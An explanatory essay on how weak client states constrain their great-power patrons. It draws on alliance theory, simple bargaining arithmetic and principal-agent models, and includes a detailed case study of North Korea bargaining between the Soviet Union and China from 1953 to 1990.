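# How small allies and client states constrain their great-power patrons

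## How a weak state can constrain a strong patron

In international politics, a patron is a great power that supplies a weaker state, its client, with protection, arms or money. The client depends on that support and in return gives loyalty, the use of its location, or services such as bases and troops. A client with a formal alliance is a junior ally. Although the patron holds almost all the material power, clients have often made their patrons do things the patrons did not want to do. Reverse leverage is this influence of a client over its patron.

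Most of the well-known cases date from the Cold War. In 1953, for example, the South Korean president Syngman Rhee released prisoners of war to break up armistice talks that Washington wanted to finish. The pattern has continued since. Shapiro (2024), in *America's Ally Problem*, recalls that in 1996 President Bill Clinton, exasperated with the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, demanded to know which of the two countries was the superpower. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would stop sending Israel certain weapons, but a week later it moved ahead with a further $1 billion in aid. Washington had also told Ukraine not to use American weapons inside Russia, but it kept supplying weapons after an unidentified force attacked the Russian city of Belgorod in American armored vehicles in May 2023. Jennifer Spindel's study of American arms sales, *Arms for influence?*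 (2023), finds that the weapons gave buyers openings to press for more without giving Washington leverage over them.

Shapiro blames three features of American politics: a political system that gives foreign lobbyists many ways to gain influence, leaders who want to appear to lead the free world, and a deep belief that breaking any commitment weakens all the others. The Soviet Union and China also struggled to control their clients, though neither had a Congress to lobby, so these features may explain the American case but cannot be the full explanation.

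### What each side supplies

Scholars already used the words "patron" and "client" in studies of villages and city political machines, where a landlord or party boss looks after followers who repay him in labor or votes. Shoemaker and Spanier (1984) applied them to states in *Patron-client state relationships*, a book about the crises of the nuclear age. As in the village, the exchange between states is unequal, but both sides want something from it.

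Patrons mainly supply weapons and promises. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016) explain in *To Arm or to Ally?* that the two burden a patron differently. A defense pact is a written pledge to help if someone attacks, so most of the burden comes later, when the patron has to fight or break its word. Arms cost money at once, but the patron can send more or fewer of them as circumstances change. A client may well get one without the other. In 2015 the United States had 32 treaty allies, which together received 2 percent of its foreign military financing. Five countries without a treaty received over 90 percent, and Israel alone received 55 percent, or $3.1 billion.

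The value of what the client provides is harder to measure. It may supply bases, soldiers and intelligence, but often its main value to the patron is that a rival does not control its territory. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described this as a difference between direct and indirect dependence. During the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on American protection. The United States depended on Western Europe indirectly. It did not need Western Europe's protection, but it needed to keep the region out of Soviet control in order to contain Soviet power.

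The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a country's dependence on imported oil should be measured by what it would have to give up to go without the oil, not by the price it pays. He credited the economist Albert Hirschman with the best statement of the same point for trade, which is that a country's gain from trading is also the harm it would suffer if the trade stopped. This applies to patrons as well as clients, so the more useful a client makes itself, the more its patron stands to lose. Each party's position therefore depends on its outside option, meaning what it would get if the relationship broke down. For a client this might be an offer from a rival patron, and for a patron it might be another island with a good harbor.

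### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies have two standard fears about each other, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the support its partner expected, or its departure from the alliance. Entrapment happens when an ally's risky or aggressive conduct drags its partner into a conflict. Snyder traced both terms to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum, and himself showed that reducing one fear tends to increase the other.

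A patron can reassure a client that fears abandonment by signing a treaty, stationing troops or publicly promising support. But a client that expects rescue if a quarrel with its neighbor becomes a war has less reason to compromise, which raises the patron's risk of entrapment. Keeping the promise vague may make the client more careful, but it may also convince the client that no help will come. The client may then leave the alliance, as Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note, and an enemy that reaches the same conclusion can become bolder. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues call the problem of protecting a client without being drawn into its wars "the patron's dilemma". Snyder identified four aims that a patron has to balance: restraining its ally, not alienating that ally, deterring its opponent and not provoking that opponent.

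Fear of losing an ally has constrained great powers in their dealings with each other too. In the decade before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, saw that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. According to Snyder, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

Entanglement differs from entrapment in that the commitment itself draws a state into a conflict, whether or not the ally behaved recklessly. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* lists entanglement among the causes of American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. It also reports that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened to behave aggressively. This is a serious reason not to treat entrapment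 as common, but it is weaker evidence that the fear of entrapment has no effect, since a patron may prevent such a war by making concessions.

These fears give both sides leverage, though the client usually fears abandonment more than the patron does because it needs more help. Snyder observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment improves a state's bargaining power over its ally, while a firm, explicit one improves its leverage over the adversary. A patron that makes a firm commitment to deter the enemy therefore loses some leverage over the client, which gives clients an interest in encouraging such commitments. The simplest way for a weak state to commit a great power is to get it to sign a defense treaty, which makes it harder for the patron to carry out a threat to desert.

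Snyder thought the dilemma was mild in Cold War Europe because security interests tied the NATO countries to the United States whatever they felt about it, and allies with little fear of losing each other could quarrel more freely. But he left aside alliances outside Europe, where he said the dynamics were somewhat different, and much of the argument about client leverage concerns Asia and the Middle East. Europe has also changed since then. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) describes growing concern among European NATO members about American abandonment since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025.

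### The "tyranny of the weak"

During the Cold War the two superpowers competed for the allegiance of smaller states, and scholars soon asked who was exploiting whom. One school held that clients had far more influence than their size warranted. Farley (2010), in *Client States*, identifies this school with the realist Hans Morgenthau and later with the "offensive realists", who expect great powers to seek as much power as they can get. In this view, a client extorts concessions by threatening to defect. By the early 1970s the argument was known as the "tyranny of the weak". *Gratuity or Tyranny* (1973), a study of the Korean alliances, opens with the debate over it, which events in Vietnam and the Middle East had revived. Some observers thought that better relations among the large powers had weakened their smaller allies, while others found the small allies as intractable as ever.

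The best-known statement of the puzzle is Robert Keohane's article "The Big Influence of Small Allies", published in *Foreign Policy* in 1971. The article describes how American allies bargained with Washington government to government, built close ties with particular agencies, and went around the government to appeal to private groups and public opinion. A friendly agency, such as a branch of the armed forces that wanted to keep its bases, would argue the ally's case from inside. The last two methods matter because they show that the patron is not a single actor with a single will. A small country that could never persuade the United States government as a whole might need to persuade only one part of it, such as the Navy.

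Half a century later James, in *Influencing the United States*, revised Keohane's list into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and "bonding", which can be political or institutional. He also noted that Keohane had looked at the matter from the American side, and asked what disadvantages the same tactics have for the allies that use them. Keohane's list does not show which tactics work, but *The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers* (1975) compared five that South Korea tried on the United States between 1950 and 1953. It ranked moral suasion as the most effective and refusal to cooperate among the least effective, which counts against the view that client leverage is mainly blackmail.

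### Baldwin's objection

Baldwin doubted that the influence of small allies was a puzzle. He grouped it with the American failure in Vietnam and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 under "the paradox of unrealized power", and argued that the paradox came from a mistake about what power is. In his usage, power means that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do, so a claim about power makes sense only if it specifies who B is (the domain) and what B is supposed to do (the scope). People instead count a country's tanks, bombs and dollars, call the total its power, and are then surprised when the country does not get its way.

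Political resources are much less fungible than money, which can buy nearly anything. A resource that works for one purpose is often hard to use for another. Nuclear-armed bombers may deter a nuclear attack, but they were of no use for quickly rescuing the *Pueblo*, the American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Some resources even become liabilities. Baldwin pointed out that possessing nuclear weapons hinders a country that wants one of its citizens to become secretary-general of the United Nations.

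The rival explanation was that the strong state had the means but lacked the skill or the will to use them. Baldwin objected that this explanation can never be proved wrong, because any failed prediction can be blamed on a lack of skill or will. He wrote that the strong state had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker." In his view, its resources suited a different kind of contest, and it had not used them badly.

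To show that a client constrained its patron, one has to identify a specific decision and give some reason to think the patron would have decided otherwise without the client's pressure. Aid that the patron already wanted to give is not evidence of constraint.

Low fungibility does not explain why patrons give way in the many disputes where their resources bear directly on the issue. If a client's army runs on the patron's fuel and ammunition, and the two disagree about what that army should do, the patron can put pressure on the client by withholding supplies. When the patron gives way instead, the explanation must lie in what it would lose by withholding them and what it expects to happen if the client is not bluffing.

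### When a patron gives way

A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose a client makes a demand and attaches a threat to it. Let C be the cost to the patron of conceding. Let L be the patron's loss if the client carries out the threat, and p the chance, as the patron sees it, that the client will do so after a refusal. Refusing then has an expected cost of p times L, and the patron prefers conceding to refusing when

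C < p × L.

A threat is credible when the patron believes the client would carry it out if refused, so credibility enters through p. The client's real intentions matter only as far as the patron can read them, so a bluff that the patron believes works as well as a sincere threat.

The patron usually has a third choice. It can discipline the client, for instance by holding back aid, at a cost D to itself. If this works, it lowers p, the chance that the client will act, to some smaller number q, and the total expected cost is D + q × L. Under the concession condition, a patron gives way when conceding costs less than either refusing or disciplining the client, counting the risk that remains after discipline.

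Suppose conceding means a loss of C = 20 for the patron, the act the client threatens would mean a loss of L = 100, and the probability of that act if the patron refuses is p = 0.3. Refusing has an expected loss of 30, so conceding is better. But suppose the patron can also discipline the client, at a loss of 10, and that this cuts the probability of the act to 0.05. The expected total loss is then 10 + 5 = 15, which is lower than under either of the other options. A patron that considered only the client's threat would miss this option and concede, losing 5 more than necessary.

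The result depends on how well discipline works. If the same punishment lowered the chance of loss only to 0.15, the patron's expected loss would be 10 + 15 = 25, and it would do better to concede. Punishment can also raise the chance of loss, because a client that loses its aid may turn to the rival patron sooner or collapse faster. In that case q is higher than p, and discipline is worse than a plain refusal. One answer to the puzzle of the folded poker hand is therefore that cutting off the ammunition may cause the loss the patron is trying to avoid.

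The case for conceding also assumes that it removes the danger. If the client in the example still had a 0.1 chance of acting after it got what it asked for, the patron would expect to lose 20 + 10 = 30 by conceding, which is no better than refusing. A client therefore has to convince its patron both that it will act if refused and that it will hold back if satisfied. C should also include the patron's losses from any further demands that a first concession invites.

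The figures above are only illustrative, since no foreign ministry has such numbers, but the methods clients use can be sorted by which quantity each one changes. A client that cares more about the outcome than its patron does can tolerate more punishment, so discipline lowers p by less. A reputation for recklessness raises p directly, and so does real weakness, because a government on the edge of collapse can fall without choosing to. Courting a rival patron, starting a nuclear weapons program or tying the patron's reputation to exposed territory all raise L. Supporters in the patron's legislature can lower C by making the concession popular at home, and raise D by making punishment politically damaging there. The patron can also work on these quantities, and its easiest move is often to find out whether L is as large as the client says.

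## Smaller allies care more and watch more closely

A patron needs time and local knowledge to find out whether a client is bluffing, and the client usually has more of both. The client also usually cares more about the dispute. These three advantages work in different ways, and a client may have one without the others. Intensity is how much an issue matters to each side. A border dispute may be a matter of survival for the client and one of several dozen problems for its patron. Attention is the time that leaders and officials spend on the issue. Information is knowledge of local conditions, such as whether a battalion that exists on paper has any soldiers.

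### Unequal stakes

Wilcox (1967) wrote in *The Influence of Small States in a Changing World* that small states got more out of American aid than the United States did. He attributed this partly to Cold War competition, but more to the bargaining advantage that a state with specific interests has over a great power with general ones.

Suppose a disputed policy is worth 50 to the client and 5 to the patron. If the patron cuts aid, the client loses 40 and the patron loses 10. The client will put up with the cut because it would lose more by giving in, and the patron would be losing 10 to gain 5. This is true even if the patron is a hundred times richer than the client. Caring more about the policy also makes the client's own threats more credible, because the patron can see that the client has reason to carry them out even if they would do it serious harm. The calculation changes if the patron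 threatens something the client values more than the policy, such as its protection against invasion. The client then has to judge whether the patron would really do it.

The classic argument about unequal stakes concerns enemies, not allies. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) asked why France lost in Algeria and the United States lost in Vietnam despite overwhelming military superiority. Neither power's survival was at stake, so the war was necessarily limited for them. It did not automatically take priority over their other social, political and economic aims, and it competed with those aims for money and political support. Without a quick victory, this competition caused divisions at home. The argument applies only partly to alliances, because a quarrel with a patron seldom threatens a client's existence as an invasion does, and the client usually needs the patron to stay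 strong.

Stakes also differ from one issue to the next. In *Small States, Great Power?*, the political scientist Tom Long (2017) objects to treating small states as a "lump of weakness" because, as Baldwin argued, power depends on the issue. In *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, Long (2022) later proposed three questions for a small state to ask before it presses a great power: how far it wants to move the great power from its present policy, how salient the issue is to the great power's policymakers, and how far those policymakers agree among themselves. Salience here covers both the intensity of the patron's interest and the attention its officials pay. These can differ, since a patron may have large interests in a country that none of its senior officials has thought about for a year.

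### Who is paying attention

In *China and Vietnam*, the political scientist Brantly Womack uses the long history of those two neighbors to explain unequal relationships in general. He argues that states with different capacities have systematically different interests and perspectives. The relationship matters more to the smaller state, so its leaders watch it more closely. In the larger state, separate agencies often make policy toward the smaller one without much coordination.

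This gives the client a chance to set the agenda. Long cites Christopher Darnton's argument that Latin American governments can do this while Washington is busy elsewhere. When American officials turn back to the region, its leaders are ready with an interpretation of the problem and a solution. An official with half an hour for the subject is likely to choose among the options already offered.

Close attention can also give a client an advantage when its patron's officials change. Kim Il Sung ruled North Korea from 1948 to 1994 and dealt with every Soviet leader from Stalin to Gorbachev. Each new official on the patron's side has to learn what the client promised the last one, and the client has little reason to help.

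But close attention can mislead. Womack pairs the larger side's "politics of inattention" with a "politics of overattention" on the smaller side, whose officials may see a deliberate plan in actions that nobody coordinated. They may then mistake a routine budget cut for the first step toward abandonment. A patron's neglect also helps only a client that wants to be left alone. A client that wants a treaty or a loan has to get the patron's attention, so Long's list of strategies includes raising an issue's salience.

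Womack does not treat the smaller state's position as a constant struggle. Carlyle Thayer, who tested the theory on Vietnam's dealings with China, describes a "mature" form of asymmetry in which the weaker state shows deference and the stronger one recognizes its autonomy. A client in such a relationship can yield on formalities and still control much of what it does.

### Agreeing and then not doing it

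A client can gain time by agreeing to a demand and then doing little about it. An open refusal invites punishment at once, but here the patron first has to discover the failure, decide whether the client was unwilling or unable, and start the argument again. East Germany's leaders did this with some Soviet instructions in the 1950s. In 2008, American officials in Islamabad worried that Pakistan had misspent as much as 70 percent of the aid it received.

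Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act for it, but the two want somewhat different things, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Eli Berman and David Lake's *Proxy Wars* (2019) applies the model to great powers that try to control threats abroad through local leaders. Powell's *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist* (2019) summarizes the main results of this work. The patron needs larger rewards or punishments when the two sides' goals are further apart, and it has more trouble rewarding the right conduct and punishing the wrong conduct when it can see less of what the agent does.

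A patron that cannot observe its client's work may have to overpay for it. Suppose a patron wants its client to patrol a border, which costs the client $1 million a month. If the patron could watch the patrols, it could pay $1 million for them. But suppose it sees only whether the month was quiet, and that 60 percent of months are quiet with patrols and 40 percent without. Patrolling then raises the client's chance of earning a reward for a quiet month by only 20 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $5 million to make patrolling worthwhile. On average, the patron pays $3 million a month for $1 million of work. The other $2 million is an informational rent, money the client earns because it knows something the patron does not. In a model by Nicholson that Powell discusses, the client collects such a rent for as long as an insurgency lasts, which gives it a reason not to defeat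 the insurgents.

Better inspection would not be enough. In Powell's model, the patron sees everything the client does and still gets very little. Each round, the patron pays the client, which then chooses how hard to try and keeps the money either way. An unsolved problem hurts the patron every round. Solving it relieves the patron but leaves the client permanently worse off, for instance with a new enemy on its border. If each year counts for 95 percent of the year before, a loss of 1 a year adds up to 20. The patron cannot safely pay 20 in advance, because the client could keep it and do nothing. A promise to pay afterwards is not credible either, because by then the client can no longer make the patron pay. As both sides become more patient, the effort the patron can buy falls toward zero and the problem lasts longer. The patron still prefers this to doing the job itself.

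Powell's example is Pakistan. In January 2018 the United States suspended security assistance until Pakistan took decisive action against the Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani network, a militant group allied with them. According to Ryan Crocker, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, Pakistanis expected the Americans to leave, as they had after the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, and thought Pakistan would then face alone an enemy it had made on America's behalf.

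Clients can also influence how a patron interprets what it sees. Long notes that for decades Rwanda shaped international narratives about its past in ways that deflected scrutiny and preserved its access to donors.

### How often local allies comply

The best figures come from Barbara Elias's *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), a study of wars in which a foreign power fought insurgents alongside a local government. She searched thousands of American, Soviet and Indian documents on the day-to-day running of five such wars and found 460 specific requests from the intervening power to its ally. The United States made 148 of them in Afghanistan, 106 in Iraq and 105 in Vietnam. The other 101 came from India in Sri Lanka and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The local governments complied fully with about a third of the requests, partly with another third and not at all with the rest. *The Critical Ally*,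 Elias's earlier dissertation on the same five wars, describes the rates as remarkably consistent.

Elias argues that whether an ally complies with a request depends on whether the patron could carry out the policy alone, as well as on whether the ally agrees with it. If both governments want a road that American engineers can build without help, the local government has an incentive to leave the work to them. If it dislikes a project that the Americans can carry out alone, it has reason to take part, because otherwise the project will go ahead without it. Giuseppe Spatafora, in a note on Elias's book, calls this second case the only situation in which the patron has significant leverage.

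Other requests, such as passing a law, require the local government to act. The ally cannot leave this work to the patron, and it can refuse if it does not want the law. The patron may threaten to withhold aid, but Elias points out in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies* that such threats are less credible when the local partner is hard to replace.

In the model, compliance also depends on whether the government is able to do what the patron asks, and an acute threat from the enemy makes compliance more likely. *The USA in Vietnam*, Elias's 2020 chapter on that war, reports that South Vietnamese compliance rose sharply after the Tet Offensive, the communist attack on the country's cities in early 1968.

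These rates probably do not hold for clients in general. Elias told Porter (*Coercing an Ally*, 2019) that she had picked wars in which the intervening power lost at least a thousand troops. A patron that has lost that many troops finds it hard to leave, so its ally may have had more leverage than an ordinary client in peacetime. A simple count also gives a minor request the same weight as a major reform and leaves out anything the patron never asked for. Most importantly, the figures measure how well clients resist demands, not how well they get a patron to do something new.

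Defiance did not always hurt the patron. Elias found that compliance had little effect on who won, partly because the intervening powers did not always give good advice. Sri Lanka's government was strong enough both to fight its insurgents and to ignore India. Local allies also had to consider a risk that the patron did not share, since the insurgents might return after the foreigners left and take revenge on those who had helped the foreigners.

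### When the patron turns its full attention

A client loses much of its advantage once the patron's leaders take up the issue themselves. In October 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro. Cuba cared as much as ever, but a nuclear war would have destroyed the Soviet Union too, and Soviet troops could remove the missiles without Cuban help. Castro was still able to keep out the inspectors Khrushchev had promised President Kennedy, because inspections on Cuban soil needed Cuban consent.

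A patron's attention does not always last long enough to settle a dispute. China had armed North Vietnam against the United States, but by 1979 Vietnam had moved to the Soviet side and invaded Cambodia, whose government China backed. China then invaded Vietnam but withdrew after about a month, and Vietnamese forces stayed in Cambodia for another ten years. Womack writes in *Asymmetry and International Relationships* that such stalemates are common when a larger side with a limited commitment meets "mortal resistance" from a smaller one. Some shifts of attention last longer. Between 2014 and 2016, China began to give the South China Sea priority in its diplomacy and put more time and resources into replacing its uncoordinated policies there with a consistent strategy.

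A crisis may also help the client. During a war the patron has more to lose if its ally collapses, so it may watch the client more closely but still find punishing it too risky.

### Measuring intensity in advance

Researchers can use how much a client cares to explain whether it gets its way only if they can measure that concern before they know the outcome. Otherwise, they can always attribute a success to the client caring more and a failure to its caring less.

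Arreguin-Toft (2001) notes that Robert Pape, a scholar of military coercion, grouped Mack's theory with those that explain outcomes by the balance of interests, which is close to explaining them by resolve. As Arreguin-Toft reads him, Mack avoided circular reasoning by inferring each side's resolve beforehand from the gap in power. The stronger side has less to fear from the weaker one, so it has less reason to make sacrifices. But this measure is crude. It predicts that the weaker side will be more determined in every unequal war, yet the stronger side won about 71 percent of 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. It also reveals little about how strong a particular commitment is. The United States, for example, lost more than 58,000 troops in Vietnam, although its survival was never at stake.

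Records made before a dispute was settled would be better evidence. They might show how often the patron's senior officials met about the issue, what each side had already given up or risked over it, and whether the client's government could survive a concession. Elias partly addressed this problem by treating the two sides' interests and the ally's compliance as separate variables. But a disagreement over policy does not show how strongly either side feels. In Powell's model, a client may also do nothing because it distrusts the patron's promises, even if it cares no more about the issue than the patron does.

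During the dispute, the patron also has difficulty judging how much the client cares, because a client gains by describing every interest as vital. Sacrifices the client has already made over the issue, such as going without aid rather than accepting the patron's terms, are harder to fake.

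## Threatening to change sides: North Korea between Moscow and Beijing

In 433 BC the island city of Corcyra, facing a war with Corinth, asked Athens for an alliance. Corcyra had no earlier claim on Athenian help, but it had one of the three largest navies in Greece. Its envoys flattered the Athenians, and New Lines Magazine's *Historic Conflicts Teach Us About Current Small-State Leverage* quotes their promise of "as much safety and honor" as they would receive. They also warned that if Athens refused and Corinth won, the ships would go to Athens' enemies. According to the historian Thucydides, who recorded the debate, the Athenians agreed to a defensive pact because they expected a larger war and did not want Corinth to have the fleet.

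The same calculation applies to a client that already has a patron. If a rival great power would take the client on, the client has an outside option, and its patron will offer up to what it would lose if the client changed sides, though it seldom has to offer that much. Suppose the patron would lose 100, the rival is offering the client 30, and the client would lose 10 in disrupted trade and useless spare parts by changing sides. The patron can then keep the client by offering slightly more than 20. If the rival raises its offer to 60, the patron has to offer slightly more than 50, although the client is doing no more for it than before. If the rival loses interest, the client can bargain only over the services it provides.

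The threat works only if the rival wants the client enough to support it and the move is feasible. East Germany's leaders sent a delegation to Beijing in 1961, but the Soviet army had several hundred thousand troops in their country and China was too far away to protect it. The client's government also has to be able to survive the change. In 1963 Ngo Dinh Nhu, the brother of South Vietnam's president, hinted at a deal with Hanoi, whose leaders wanted to replace his government. Finally, the two patrons must not act together, because a client that both refuse has no other patron to turn to.

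North Korea met these conditions for much of the Cold War. It bordered both the Soviet Union and China, its government could work with either, and from the late 1950s the two competed to lead the communist world.

### Two patrons after the Korean War

North Korea's own archives are closed, so historians have reconstructed its dealings with Moscow and Beijing from the files of its former allies. These files are better evidence of what the patrons thought than of what Kim Il Sung thought. The best-known book, Charles Armstrong's *Tyranny of the Weak* (2013), is not a reliable source. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2019 that Columbia University had found plagiarism in it and that the publisher had taken it out of print. Balázs Szalontai, another historian of North Korea, said that many of the Russian and East German documents Armstrong cited did not exist.

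*China and the Post-War Reconstruction of North Korea, 1953-1961* (Shen and Xia, 2012) gives detailed aid figures from Chinese, Soviet and East European records. In September 1953, two months after the armistice, Kim obtained 1 billion rubles ($250 million) from Moscow. In November he went to Beijing, where China wrote off a wartime debt of 729 million yuan (about $360 million) and promised 800 million yuan ($400 million) in new aid over four years. China's aid in 1954 was 3.4 percent of its budget. Chinese soldiers who stayed after the war also rebuilt bridges, dams and houses for free.

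Some historians see this generosity as an attempt to outbid Moscow. Shen and Xia disagree, because China relied on the Soviet Union for its own reconstruction and could not compete with it so soon after the war. They think Mao Zedong wanted to repair relations with the North Koreans, whom the Chinese had alienated during the fighting. If they are right, China's largest gift of the decade had nothing to do with a threat to change sides.

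### The joint intervention of 1956

Kim's rivals in the ruling party included Koreans who had come from the Soviet Union and others who had worked with the Chinese communists. At a party meeting in August 1956, some of them attacked his policies and personality cult. Kim purged them, and several fled to China. The next month in Beijing, Mao and Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, agreed to send a joint delegation to Pyongyang. Both patrons had ample leverage. North Korea depended heavily on Soviet aid, and China still had some 440,000 troops in the country, as the historian Sergey Radchenko notes in ChinaFile's *Why Won’t China Help With North Korea?* (2017).

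Mikoyan led the delegation with Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese forces in the Korean War. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Meeting* (1956) shows them urging Kim and his colleagues on 20 September to rehabilitate the men they had purged. Three days later the party readmitted those men to its Central Committee.

Historians disagree about how far the two powers meant to go. Radchenko thinks Moscow was quite possibly considering Kim's removal, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Szalontai, drawing on East European archives, argues in *"You Have No Political Line of Your Own"* (*Cold War International History Project Bulletin, Issue 14/15*, 2004) that the two powers wanted only to reverse the purge. In any case, Mao would not have helped to overthrow Kim. He warned Mikoyan against it, partly because somebody might later use the precedent against Mao himself. He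 also did not want to act as Moscow's proxy.

Kim promised not to repeat his mistakes and then did little to correct them. A Soviet document from December 1956 reports that his party still believed it had exposed a hostile group and had been magnanimous in taking its members back (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1956). He purged them for good in early 1958. The Hungarian uprising of October 1956 had distracted both patrons, and according to the Wilson Center's summary, James Person's working paper on the North Korean opposition concludes that only this distraction saved Kim.

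For about a year after the intervention, Kim had little success playing the patrons off against each other. China refused him another 50 million yuan in September 1956. In November his government proposed that the United Nations help unify Korea and arrange for foreign troops to leave. Mao told the Soviet ambassador that Kim might follow Josip Tito, the Yugoslav leader who had broken with Moscow, but did not offer Kim more aid to prevent it. The Soviet Union sent extra wheat early in 1957. By July it too had lost patience, and Nikita Khrushchev told his colleagues that Kim should pay his debts or get no new loan.

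Mao's attitude changed later in 1957, when he began to see China as a joint leader of the communist bloc and needed supporters. At a conference in Moscow that November, he apologized to Kim for the intervention and offered to withdraw all Chinese troops. They had left by the end of 1958, so China gave up its most direct means of pressure on Kim just as its rivalry with Moscow was beginning.

### The bidding of 1960 and the treaties of 1961

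In May 1960, soon after Moscow had balked at a new request for aid, Kim went secretly to Beijing and took China's side in its ideological quarrel with Khrushchev. Two weeks later Moscow invited him too. Soviet officials there showed him the minutes of the 1956 conversation in which Mao had compared him to Tito, and they blamed that year's intervention entirely on the Chinese. Kim was furious and promised to stand by the Soviet party on major issues. In August the Soviet Union wrote off 760 million rubles ($190 million) of North Korea's military debt and postponed repayment of another 140 million.

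Chinese diplomats reported the write-off to Beijing in September. In October China agreed to lend North Korea 420 million rubles ($105 million). Premier Zhou Enlai told the North Koreans they could delay repaying Chinese loans for ten or twenty years, or leave the debt to future generations. China also supplied 230,000 tons of grain that year, although its own people were starving.

The same month, Khrushchev cancelled a planned visit to Pyongyang. Kim then pleaded ill health and did not go to Moscow for the anniversary of the October Revolution. He did not visit the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang for the occasion either, although in October he had attended every event for a visiting Chinese military delegation. On 24 December Moscow signed agreements to expand a steelworks and build two power stations and an oil refinery. According to Shen and Xia, it did so to stop North Korea from drifting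 further toward Beijing. This sequence is the best evidence in the case that one patron's offers led the other to give more, because each made a large concession within months of the other's and China gave away food it badly needed.

Kim had been seeking a Soviet defense treaty since 1959. He signed one in Moscow on 6 July 1961, then flew to Beijing and signed another on 11 July. North Korean officials had given the Chinese a draft of the Soviet treaty, which the Chinese used as a model for their own. China and North Korea settled the text in less than two weeks. The Soviet treaty was to run for ten years, while the Chinese one had no end date and, in Shen and Xia's reading, gave a stronger security guarantee.

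Shen and Xia attribute the Chinese treaty to China's own strategy rather than to Kim's diplomatic skill. Mao had written in March 1960 that China should agree if North Korea or Vietnam wanted an alliance that included military aid, so China would probably have signed some agreement even without the Soviet treaty. The Soviet offer explains China's haste and perhaps the better terms. But a client needs little skill to benefit from this kind of rivalry, because when each patron is afraid of losing it, the client may only have to let one see what the other has offered.

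### The cost of taking sides

In October 1961 Khrushchev renewed his public attack on Stalin's personality cult. Kim, who had modeled his own cult on Stalin's, moved toward Beijing. Moscow suspended its annual delivery of 100,000 tons of grain and demanded the goods North Korea owed it. China agreed in January 1962 to cancel all of North Korea's debts, but the Great Leap Forward, Mao's failed industrialization campaign, had left the Chinese economy in ruins. China could not supply the textile spindles North Korea wanted, so it asked the North Koreans to remove some from Chinese mills that had stopped production.

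The other article in the *Bulletin*, Bernd Schäfer's *Weathering the Sino-Soviet Conflict*, uses East German files to trace the next few years. Moscow put off a decision on free anti-aircraft systems, and after 1963 aid from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe almost ran out. In Prague in December 1962, Vice Premier Ri Ju-yeon used three apples to explain the problem to East European delegates. He called one China and another the Soviet Union, then placed the third, Korea, between them and cut it in half. He asked whether each side should get half, then said this was impossible.

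Schäfer writes that the Soviets and East Europeans expected China's economic weakness to make Kim reconsider siding with China, and it did. In July 1965 the East German ambassador reported that North Korea had suffered four years of stagnation. The Chinese had also asked for a commission to monitor how North Korea used their aid, which the North Koreans resented. By then Khrushchev had fallen and Soviet military aid had resumed. A major economic agreement with Moscow followed in March 1967.

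Relations with China meanwhile became dangerous. During the Cultural Revolution, the campaign of radical upheaval that Mao began in 1966, loudspeakers along the border broadcast denunciations of the "Korean revisionists" and both countries massed troops there. In 1969 Chinese soldiers crossed into North Korea. Kim later told East German leader Erich Honecker that he had ordered his men not to shoot, and that the Chinese then withdrew. He also said North Korea could not concentrate its troops in the north and south at the same time. According to Radchenko, Mao sought Kim's friendship again only a year later, in return for Kim's acknowledgment of China's leadership.

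### Whether Kim manipulated his patrons

The Sino-Soviet rivalry accounts for less of the aid than the story of 1960 suggests. According to South Korean statistics, North Korea received $2.04 billion in aid from socialist countries up to the 1970s, $1.65 billion of it between 1950 and 1960. About four-fifths therefore arrived before the Soviet Union and China had openly split. But the totals are uncertain. Soviet statistics put China's free aid at only $225 million by April 1960, less than the wartime debt China cancelled in 1953.

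Kim gained more in independence. After 1956 the two patrons never again intervened jointly in his party, and he removed everyone in it who might have served as their ally. Kathryn Weathersby, who coordinated research on North Korea in its allies' archives, says in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP in the News* that China and Russia gained very little leverage from their aid. Both patrons could still refuse him things that mattered. In 1962 the Soviet Union and its allies made clear that they opposed an attack on South Korea, and Kim toned down his talk of one. In the mid-1960s Mao refused his request for an atomic bomb.

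The order of events suggests that Kim bargained skillfully in 1960 but mostly reacted to his patrons after that. He turned to Beijing after Khrushchev's speech and back toward Moscow when China could not supply what he needed, and the border crisis grew out of China's internal politics. Despite its pro-Chinese rhetoric, North Korea still traded more with the Soviet Union than with China in 1962 and 1963, which Schäfer attributes more to economic desperation than to astuteness. Kim had good reason to avoid choosing, because once he had visibly taken China's side, Moscow stopped competing for his support and waited for China to disappoint him.

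### From abandonment in 1990 to the war in Ukraine

The threat to change sides lost its value when Moscow stopped caring which side North Korea was on. Weathersby (2025) recounts in *North Korea's Relations with Russia* that the Soviet Union recognized South Korea in 1990 in return for $3 billion, half in loans and the rest in cash and South Korean capital goods. The deal also required Moscow to end military aid to the North. Kim's government threatened to recognize the independence of several Soviet republics, and Moscow responded by demanding world market prices for its oil, in hard currency. North Korea could not pay, so the deliveries stopped and the North's economy began to collapse.

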